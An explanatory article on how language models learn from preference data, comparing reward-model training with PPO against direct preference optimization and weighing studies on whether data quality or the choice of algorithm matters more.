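# Preference data quality and choice of training algorithm in aligning language models

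## How a model learns from preference data

A language model goes through several stages of training before anyone uses it as an assistant. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers. Many developers then add preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. In a well-known early example, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) applied SFT and preference training to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

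This kind of training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). A collection of these pairs is called preference data. A person who labels the pairs is called an annotator, and an AI model that does so is called an AI labeller.

Suppose the prompt asks how to get a coffee stain out of a wool jumper. Answer A recommends blotting it with cool water and a little wool detergent, and answer B recommends scrubbing it with hot water and bleach, which would ruin the wool. An annotator picks A. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. Both answers may be right, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the pair.

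There are two main routes from that label to a changed model.

### The route through a reward model

The older route first trains a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score. Annotators supply choices and no scores, so developers need an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

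$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred when the scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. The formula therefore allows for some disagreement on close pairs. The assumption is still strong. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that real preferences break it, since people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and different annotators want different things.

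The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training then minimizes this loss (a loss function is the formula that a training run tries to make small), where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the blotting answer half a point above the bleach answer, the loss on the jumper pair is 0.47. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 0.97, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and each ranking yielded every possible pair of those answers, up to 36 per prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt, and that scores for answers unlike the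 labelled ones are extrapolation.

Only now does the language model itself start to change. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, trains it on its own new answers. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes answers that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. The aim is to maximize

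$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $y$ is an answer that the model has just written, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. If an answer has a reward of 2.0, its log-probability has risen from −45 under the starting model to −40 now, and $\beta$ is 0.05, then the penalty is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 and the reward after the penalty is 1.75.

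The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from. Without the penalty, the language model can learn to produce text that the reward model overrates, or to give the same high-scoring answer every time.

In this route, the jumper pair trains the reward model but not the language model. The reward model then scores answers that no annotator has read. The prompts can also be new. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and another 31,000, with no human labels, for PPO.

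### The direct route

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, and used the fact that it has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the ideal model takes the starting model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the answer's reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranged for the reward, here divided by $\beta$, this becomes

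$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Putting the remainder into the reward model's loss produces the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

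The symbols have the same meanings as before. Each fraction compares an answer's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the starting model, and this change in probability takes the place of the reward.

Some invented log-probabilities for the jumper pair illustrate how the loss works. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so large negative numbers are normal. A number closer to zero means a more likely answer.

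| Answer | Starting model | Model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blot with cool water (chosen) | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Scrub with bleach (rejected) | −40 | −43 | −3 |

The starting model leaned towards bleach. Training has since moved the two answers apart by 2 − (−3) = 5. With $\beta$ at 0.1 that becomes 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. Before the first update both changes were zero and the loss was 0.69. The next update will again push the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, though with less force, because DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently orders it. (A pair with the wrong label gets the same treatment, so the more firmly the model ranks the two answers correctly, the harder the label pulls the other way.)

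The loss depends only on the gap. If the third column were −44 and −47, the chosen answer would have fallen by 2 and the rejected one by 7, but the gap would still be 5 and the loss would still be 0.47. The model would be less likely to give the good advice than it was before training, and the lost probability would have gone to answers that nobody compared. This also happens in real training. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on the subject, describes it in the training of Olmo 1B, a small open model.

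### Online and offline training

PPO and DPO can train the language model on different answers even when they start from the same labelled pairs. Standard DPO trains it on the blotting and bleach answers because those are in the dataset. PPO trains it on answers it generates during training, which might include a suggestion to use white vinegar. The reward model then has to predict, based on what it learned from the labelled pairs, how an annotator would have judged that suggestion.

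Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, while online training scores answers that the model writes during training. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) isolated this difference in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by changing only where the answers came from and keeping the prompts, loss function and original preference data the same. They also explain why it is not obvious that online training should do better. The new answers are scored by a model that learned about preferences only from the same original pairs, whereas a program that tries new moves in a game finds out the true score.

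DPO can also run online. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the current model writes several answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them. The DPO loss then updates the model, with the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest as the rejected one, and the loop repeats with new answers. Because this version needs a reward model, it lacks one of DPO's attractions.

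In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested a range of settings from offline to fully online by varying how many updates they made to the model before copying its new weights to the version that writes the answers. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, a GPT-4 model acting as judge preferred the answers of the model trained with offline DPO in 53.2% of comparisons, and those of the model trained with fully online DPO in 83.1%. The figure for GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, was 75.2%. In that experiment, the source of the answers made more difference than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning, which is a good reason to treat them as separate choices.

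### What "data quality" and "algorithm" cover

Both terms bundle several things together, and studies that appear to disagree are sometimes measuring different parts.

The quality of preference data depends on the prompts, on which models wrote the two answers, and on how the answers differ apart from quality. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) graded the prompts in public preference datasets and found that in most of the datasets, better-written prompts went with higher-scoring chosen answers. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured answer lengths in three public datasets. Chosen answers averaged 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624 in Arena Human Preference, compared with 79 and 73 in HH-RLHF. A model trained on Arena Human Preference could easily learn to favor longer answers.

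The difference in quality between the two answers also matters. If every rejected answer is terrible, the model may learn to avoid serious faults but not subtler ones. Pairs that are very close in quality show finer distinctions, but their labels are less reliable. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) treats the size of this gap as a design decision, and finds a trade-off between having wide gaps and having a set of comparisons that links the whole range of answers.

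Most people who talk about data quality mean label correctness, which is whether the annotator marked the answer that is better by the standard the developer meant to apply. A dataset with flawless labels can still be poor if it leaves out the tasks that matter. A model trained on ten thousand correct pairs about laundry learns little about how to answer a question on housing benefit. Chang and colleagues had a version of this problem. They kept prompts with complex constraints out of their preference stage because their ready-made reward model could not judge them reliably.

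OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT were about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model reflects the stated preferences of those contractors and of the researchers, which they distinguished from "human values" more broadly. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the high cost of human labels as one reason for the growing interest in AI labellers. According to Lambert, a strong model now supplies the labels for most DPO training.

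"Algorithm" covers four choices. Two of them are whether to train online or offline and which family of methods to use. The families are reinforcement learning against a reward model, as in PPO and GRPO, and direct methods such as DPO.

Direct methods vary considerably in their loss functions. Identity preference optimization (IPO) aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, while DPO keeps rewarding a wider one. SimPO drops the starting model from the formula and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. Conservative DPO assumes that a certain share of the labels mark the wrong answer as preferred.

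The best values for settings such as $\beta$ and the learning rate can depend on the data side. In PPO runs from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a larger reward model worked better with a $\beta$ of 0.0325 than with the usual 0.05.

The boundary between the two lists is blurry. Developers often call preference data "on-policy" when its answers come from the model they are training or a close relative, and Lambert considers such data important for good results. Using it gives offline training some of the benefits of online training. Whether the gain is credited to the data or to the algorithm then depends partly on how one classifies it.

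In 2026, the later stages of training include both preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in which a program verifies that a sum is right or that code passes its tests. Chang and colleagues at Amazon put checkable tasks soon after SFT and preference training last, to improve open-ended answers that no program can check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often leave out preference training for reasoning and agent work.

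Researchers disagree about what most affects the results of training on preference data. Some think the quality of the data matters more than the algorithm. Others think the choice of algorithm matters as much, and they point mainly to online training. A third group thinks nobody can separate the two contributions in general, because how much an algorithm helps depends on the data.

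## The view that data quality matters more

On this view, a developer who wants better results from preference training should improve the preference pairs before trying another algorithm. Lambert argued for this in 2024 in the newsletter Interconnects. TRL, a popular open-source library for preference training, already had seven loss functions for DPO alone, with more on the way. Lambert, who had helped build the library, thought the differences among such variants were "normally less than the variation between popular datasets used for alignment", and expected the best academic and open-source groups to distinguish themselves by their work on datasets.

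The claim compares only how much results vary among loss functions, such as IPO and SimPO, with how much they vary among datasets. It leaves open how much online training might add. Lambert based the claim on *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a study that Lambert co-wrote and that started the argument in its present form.

### Fourteen datasets and one model

Ivison and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, published *Unpacking DPO and PPO* in June 2024 and revised it that October. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 already trained with SFT, on each of 14 preference datasets. They tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall score is the average of the six category scores.

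Before any preference training the model scored 56.8. Afterwards it scored anything from 51.5 to 61.0, depending on the dataset. These are nine of the results:

| Dataset | Who or what judged the answers | Pairs | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, separate scores averaged | AI | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, single overall score | AI | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 |
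| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Votes on web posts | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| SHP-2 | Votes on web posts | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteers | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Volunteers | 34,269 | 51.5 |

Dataset size explains little of the difference in results. HelpSteer did about as well as HH-RLHF despite having one-seventeenth as many pairs, and training on half a million comparisons from SHP-2 changed the model's score by only a tenth of a point.

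The two UltraFeedback rows make the cleanest comparison because they share the same prompts and pool of answers. In one version, the chosen answer is the one with the higher overall score from GPT-4. In the other, GPT-4 scored qualities such as helpfulness separately, and the chosen answer is the one with the higher average. Using the average instead of the overall score added 0.7 points.

Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena data, which is at the bottom of the table, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The data came from volunteers comparing chatbots' answers, and Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. If safety is left out of the average, the Arena model scores slightly higher than the starting model (50.2 against 49.8), and the spread across all 14 datasets shrinks from 9.5 points to about 5.5. A good part of the original spread therefore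 comes from one category and one source of data. The Arena labels may accurately record what those volunteers liked, but they were poor labels for a developer who wanted a safe assistant.

Better preference data helped the model use what it already knew but added almost nothing to its knowledge. The best dataset raised the truthfulness score by almost 13 points and the instruction-following score by more than 8, but no dataset changed the factual knowledge score by more than a point.

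Ivison and colleagues then compared the algorithms by taking five of the datasets, cutting the large ones down to 60,908 pairs, and training with both DPO and PPO on the same pairs. PPO did better on all five, by 0.7 points on average. Its lead ranged from 0.1 points on HH-RLHF to 1.2 on UltraFeedback and on the 2023 Arena data. PPO helped most in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but scored 2.5 points lower than DPO in truthfulness. The best of the five datasets beat the worst by 6.3 points with either algorithm. The case for data rests mainly on how much larger that gap is than PPO's lead, which was at most 1.2 points on any dataset.

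Using a larger reward model in the PPO runs, or training the reward model on more data, helped less than one might expect. A reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion raised the overall score from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Training the smaller reward model on about 260,000 pairs from six datasets, instead of UltraFeedback alone, raised its score on RewardBench (a test of reward models) from 61.0 to 79.8, but the language model trained against it got slightly worse overall, at 61.6. The prompts mattered when the goal was narrow. A 70B reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set raised accuracy on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. Mixing math and coding prompts into a general run didn't help overall.

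Ivison and colleagues concluded that data quality matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model, and then the prompts. By Lambert's tally in Interconnects, training on HH-RLHF, which Lambert calls the noisier dataset, added 1.3 points to the starting model, switching to UltraFeedback added another 2.9, and switching to PPO added another 1.2.

The October revision did not change these figures. It added a significance test, in which PPO's average lead was significant at the 5% level, and some runs on the newer Llama 3 8B. That model scored 61.3 after SFT, 64.1 after DPO and 64.9 after PPO, or 65.8 after PPO with the large reward model. One sentence in the revised text puts DPO ahead of PPO on Llama 3, but in the reported scores PPO is ahead, except in a run with mixed prompts that dropped to 58.9. Because these runs didn't compare preference datasets, they are evidence only about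 the algorithm.

### Filtering out doubtful pairs

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and IBM Research revisited the question with newer models in *When Data is the Algorithm*. They trained eight models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on each of five public datasets, keeping each model's training settings the same across datasets. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.09 on 14 benchmarks after SFT. After DPO, its average ranged from 50.16 with a dataset of coding pairs to 53.96 with TuluDPO. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the range was 57.02 to 59.56. The choice of dataset clearly made a difference, though a smaller one than in the older comparison.

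To check the labels, a separate reward model scored both answers in every pair. In four of the five datasets, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The share was higher in the coding dataset, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot.

Some of the other 20 to 30% of pairs are near-ties, where either order is defensible. The reward model also makes errors, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the label is wrong. But the mismatched pairs did seem to do harm. When Djuhera and colleagues removed them and changed nothing else, the average score rose by about 0.5 to 1.5 points in all ten cases they tried (five datasets, two models).

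They then built a new mixture, UltraMix, out of all five datasets. The first version kept a pair only if

- another model had rated the prompt good or excellent, and not very easy;
- the reward model agreed with the label;
- the chosen answer scored above the bottom quarter of its dataset, or in the top fifth for the coding set.

Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs. Llama's average score with this data was 54.16, barely better than with the unfiltered TuluDPO, and it was worse at coding and following instructions. The filters had removed too many ordinary requests for information and reasoning problems. Putting back 17,000 math and coding pairs raised the average to 55.36. Adding another 3,000 pairs, with prompts of only average quality but high-scoring answers, raised it to 56.04.

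The final version of UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and training Llama on it took 8 GPU hours instead of 11. UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. About 81% of its pairs come from TuluDPO, so it is mostly a cleaned-up version of that dataset.

No single filter accounts for this. When each was applied alone to the pooled data, the check on the order of the answers gave Llama a score of 51.74 and the check on prompt quality gave 53.29, both worse than plain TuluDPO. The 3,000 plainer pairs, which a strict quality filter would reject, added about 0.7 points. "Quality" in this result therefore means something close to having the right mix of tasks and mostly correct labels.

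The reported numbers may also be slightly inflated, because Djuhera and colleagues adjusted the recipe after seeing which benchmarks had suffered, and then reported success on the same benchmarks. The six additional models show that the recipe works on other models, but not that it works on other tests.

### How good the chosen answer is

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answers in preference pairs matters most. If those are excellent, it makes relatively little difference how bad the rejected answers are.

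The argument starts with the model that DPO would arrive at if it minimized its loss perfectly. Let $\pi_w(y|x)$ be how often answer $y$ turns up as the chosen answer to prompt $x$, and $\pi_l(y|x)$ how often it turns up as the rejected one. If the two are drawn independently, the ideal model is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

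DPO raises the starting model's probability of whatever appears more often among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. Unlike the usual derivation of DPO, this one doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption. In the special case where $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting model itself, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and only $\pi_w$ is left. The trained model's answers then have the same distribution as the chosen answers, so they are no better on average.

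The coffee-stained jumper example, with invented numbers, shows why the rejected answer matters less. Suppose the only possible answers are to blot it, bleach it or boil it. The starting model gives these probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Chosen answers (blot / bleach / boil) | Rejected answers (blot / bleach / boil) | Chance of "blot" after training |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 20 / 70 / 10 | 77% |
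| 80 / 10 / 10 | 20 / 10 / 70 | 73% |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 20 / 70 / 10 | 46% |

Replacing one kind of bad advice with another among the rejected answers hardly changes the outcome, but putting more bad advice among the chosen answers changes it a great deal.

The independence assumption is the main weakness of this argument, because in a real dataset somebody compared the two answers with each other. But the experiments support the same conclusion. Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank them. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on different pairings of these answers, and tested it on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for the AI judge's bias toward long answers. The model scored 12.7 before this training. When the rejected answer was always the worst, changing the chosen answer from the fourth-best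 to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen answer was always the best, changing the rejected answer from the worst to the second-best lowered the score only to 33.6.

Pan and colleagues also tested the common advice to use pairs with a wide gap in quality. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap about constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap while holding the chosen answers constant added 0.8 to 1.4. They infer that wide gaps have worked mostly because people usually widen a gap by finding a better chosen answer. A pair still needs some gap, because if the chosen and rejected answers come from the same distribution, the fraction in the formula equals one everywhere and the model learns nothing.

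In one set-up, nearly all of the benefit of preference training came from imitating good answers. The chosen answers were fixed, and the rejected ones came from the model in training. Under these conditions, for small $\beta$, the DPO update is approximately the SFT update on the chosen answers, plus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. On the UltraFeedback prompts, plain SFT on the chosen answers scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval, and this form of DPO scored 37.6. On a smaller set of prompts, the scores were 18.7 and 19.0.

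### Good judgements or good answers

This seems to conflict with a finding from the 2024 study. Ivison and colleagues concluded that the quality of the judgements (which answer is chosen and which is rejected) matters more than the quality of the answers themselves. Their evidence came from a further experiment on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models. They divided those models into strong, middling and weak groups and built 10,000 pairs from each, using GPT-4's scores to decide which answer was chosen. The models trained on these pairs scored 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. If better answers made better training data, the model trained on the strong group's answers should have scored highest.

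Both findings could be true, because the experiments changed different things. Ivison and colleagues grouped models by their average score, but within each group they still used the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen one. A weak model sometimes writes a good answer, and this method would select it. Pan and colleagues ranked the answers to each prompt and used a fourth-best answer as the chosen one. That probably made the quality of the chosen answers differ much more than grouping by model did.

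The two ideas also overlap, because the annotator's judgement decides which answer is marked as chosen. If an annotator marks the bleach answer as better, that one mistake makes the label wrong and the chosen answer bad. When Djuhera and colleagues dropped the pairs where their reward model disagreed with the label, they removed both doubtful judgements and chosen answers that had scored lower than the rejected ones, so either idea could explain their gain.

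A difference in tests doesn't explain the conflict. Pan and colleagues saw their largest effect on AlpacaEval, but in the 2024 experiment the strong group had no clear lead in either the average over 11 benchmarks or the instruction-following score, which includes AlpacaEval. The instruction-following scores were 47.6 for the strong group, 48.2 for the middle group and 46.2 for the weak one.

The evidence seems too weak to show whether the source of the answers or the accuracy of the labels matters more, because neither team varied both in the same experiment. The evidence that judgement matters more consists only of three scores within a point of each other and the 0.7 points from averaging GPT-4's separate ratings. A safer practical rule is that the answer marked as better must really be good, and carefully judging a varied pool of answers is a way to achieve this that takes few resources.

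### Objections

The most direct challenge to this view is an experiment in which label quality seemed not to matter. In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) used DPO to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on a dataset that has preferences from both people and GPT-4 Turbo. They then repeated the training with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in 5, 25, 50 or 75% of pairs. On MT Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers, the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences scored 6.99 with no pairs swapped, 7.08 with half swapped and 6.98 with three quarters swapped. With human preferences, the scores were 6.72, 6.70 and 6.58.

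This result is surprising. When half the labels are reversed at random, they carry no information about which answer is better, and when three quarters are reversed, most of them mark the worse answer as better. A model that learned from those labels should have scored lower. The explanation is probably that DPO had not improved the score on this test even with the intact human labels. The model scored 6.75 before preference training and very slightly less after it. When Devanathan and colleagues varied the amount of human-labelled data, the scores ranged from 6.54 to 6.90 with no trend, which suggests that chance alone produces differences as large as any seen with the reversed labels.

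MT Bench scores could still reflect damage from reversed labels, though. When conservative DPO replaced DPO, reversing three quarters of the labels lowered the scores to about 5.4. A better value of $\beta$ also raised the score of the DPO model trained on intact human labels from 6.72 to 7.18, a larger change than any amount of label reversal had made with DPO. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that labels don't matter, and somewhat better evidence that poor tuning can keep a model from benefiting from good labels. Even in this study, the source of the labels may have mattered. Three in-house annotators, who didn't know which model was which, preferred the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences in 63 of 160 comparisons and the one trained on human preferences in 46.

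Another worry is that "quality" in these studies usually means a high score from another model. GPT-4 graded UltraFeedback, and reward models graded the answers for both Djuhera and Pan. If the grader and the AI judge on the final test both score a certain polished style highly, "better data" may partly mean data that fits their shared bias. This concern applies most to the AlpacaEval results. When Pan and colleagues improved only the chosen answers, the score rose by 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but by only 1.1 on GSM8K, where an answer is either right or wrong, and by 0.9 on IFEval, which checks whether the model followed instructions such as a word limit. The concern applies less to UltraMix, because it also improved GSM8K scores, which a grader's stylistic bias can't do. Llama scored 82.48 with UltraMix and 79.48 with TuluDPO, while Qwen scored 82.70 and 76.84.

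The same pair may also be good for one model and bad for another. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports this, based on an estimate of how much each pair helps or hurts a given model on held-out validation data. If so, a pair's quality depends partly on the model being trained, and an outside reward model can't fully measure it. UltraMix's success on eight different models suggests that some pairs are worth removing for nearly any model, but a selection made for one particular model might do better still.

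The strongest objection to this view concerns how data and algorithms were compared. Djuhera and Pan varied the data but used DPO throughout, so their results can show that data matters but not that it matters more than the algorithm. Only Ivison and colleagues varied both, and the size of each effect depends on which datasets and algorithms they compared. Including a very poor dataset can always make data look more important. Leaving out the Chatbot Arena data cuts the spread among their five datasets from 6.3 points to 4.3 under DPO and 4.9 under PPO. That is still several times the largest gain from switching algorithms, so the finding holds without that dataset.

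The view has weaker support for its claim that the choice of algorithm matters less. The study compared two algorithms, in one team's implementation, on language models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. In Interconnects, Lambert mentions private conversations in which people said PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5%" on average, without saying on which tests. He also noted in 2024 that everyone was recommending online DPO but that it hadn't yet led to meaningfully better models. Lanchantin and colleagues got their 30-point gain from fully online DPO a year later.

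## The view that the choice of algorithm matters as much

On this view, two developers with the same preference pairs can end up with very different models if one trains offline and the other online. A fixed dataset contains labels only for answers written before training began, so it can't cover the new mistakes a model starts to make as it changes. Online training can catch these mistakes because it scores the model's current answers. People who hold this view mostly mean the choice between offline and online training, and much less often the choice of loss function.

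### What a fixed dataset leaves out

Take the coffee-stained jumper again, with blotting as the chosen answer and bleach as the rejected one. Offline training with DPO might go like this:

1. The model becomes less likely to recommend bleach.
2. The probability that bleach loses has to go somewhere. Some goes to blotting, and some may go to advice that no annotator compared, such as blotting the stain and then putting the jumper in a hot dryer.
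3. The dryer would shrink the wool, but no pair contains this advice, so no term in the loss directly pushes it down.
4. The model already ranks the two labelled answers correctly, so further updates on this pair are weak, and the dryer advice stays.

In online training, the model would eventually write the dryer answer itself. If the reward model had learned from other pairs that heat damages wool, it would give that answer a low score, and the next update would make the answer rarer. If the model then drifted toward another bad answer, the same process would repeat.

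Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reduced the problem to three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two 50% each and never gives the third. The only preference pair marks the first as better than the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for those two, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

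This reaches zero whenever $b$ is zero, whatever $a$ is. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has a loss of zero. PPO can't produce this model, because its KL penalty is infinite if the model gives an answer that the starting model never gives. DPO's derivation includes the same penalty, but its loss measures drift from the starting model only on answers in the dataset.

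The paper's general theorem is that every solution PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but the DPO loss has other minima that PPO can't reach. The three-answer case is extreme, because real language models give every answer at least a tiny probability. But a milder version of the problem appeared in a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, where DPO raised the probability of an answer outside the preference pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some answers outside the data, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting those errors.

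### PPO and DPO in 2024

When Xu and colleagues did their study, DPO models were doing well on academic benchmarks, but ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. To find out why, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and safety separately. The model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time when trained with offline DPO and 99.5% of the time when trained with PPO.

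DPO did poorly partly because the starting model's answers were unlike those in the dataset. Extra SFT on the dataset's safe answers raised the safety rate to 71.8%. Dropping pairs in which both answers were safe, or both unsafe, raised it to 95.8%, so better use of the data closed most of the gap with PPO. Xu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, a version of online DPO that generates new answers only between rounds. After four rounds the safety rate was 99.9%, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

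On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better than offline DPO's by 42% to 30%, and better than iterative DPO's by 36% to 28%. The rest were ties.

The differences were largest on programming problems. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after offline DPO. Test cases determined which programs were correct, so annotators' errors did not affect the results.

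A score of zero looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of offline learning, and Xu and colleagues report that the DPO model wrote meaningless code. Lanchantin and colleagues later found that DPO training often went wrong suddenly, and that raising one optimizer setting made this rarer. PPO had also needed adjustments. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming dataset, SFT alone scored 38.6% and a basic version of PPO scored 18.0%. Normalizing the reward signal, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised PPO's score to 44.4%, 26 points above the basic version.

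The advantage of reinforcement learning over DPO largely disappeared when DPO was run online. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on math problems, and its score on Math500 rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO, 58.7% with online DPO and 58.1% with GRPO.

The answers didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. DPO scored 58.9% when the model that wrote the answers received new weights only once every 100 updates. On chat prompts, that interval made training unstable, but refreshing the weights every 10 updates gave an AlpacaEval score of 81.6, close to the 83.1 of fully online DPO. So a model seems to need examples of its recent mistakes.

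### Online and offline training on the same labels

The chat experiment shows a weakness in these comparisons. An existing reward model labelled new answers throughout the online run, so online training had more labels, and those labels came from a model trained on data that the offline run never saw directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) removed this difference as far as they could.

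In one experiment, researchers trained models from the Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts. They used the same SFT model and preference pairs to train an offline DPO model and a reward model. For online DPO, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. The loss, optimizer and settings were the same as for offline DPO. The online model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when both methods had only a fraction of the labels. A second pass of offline DPO over the data did not close the gap. Online training also improved the finished offline model without any new human labels.

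As Tang and colleagues noted, it isn't obvious why this should work when the reward model learned only from the original pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches lead to the same model under ideal conditions, where training finds the exact optimum and the reward model and language model can represent the same set of reward functions.

They also doubt the usual account, in which a model learns by seeing its own mistakes. A driving program that drifts towards the edge of the road can practice steering back, but an ordinary language model can't delete a token it has already written. The low score on a bad answer is also only an estimate from the reward model.

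Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model has to learn what a good summary looks like, while a language model has to learn which token to produce at every step. If the simpler skill takes fewer examples to learn, a set of labels can be enough to train a good reward model but too small to train a good language model directly. Online training then uses the reward model to train the language model.

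Several results fit this. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of equal size. Online training on nearly three times as many posts, with the reward model supplying the extra labels, hardly helped, so the amount of generated data doesn't explain the gain.

The explanation also predicts that online training should stop helping when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, where online training added about one point at most. It added nothing when they scored summaries by overlap with a reference summary, which a judge would have to know and could then copy. These are good tests, though both involve summarization. The explanation also implies that the gap would vanish with unlimited labels.

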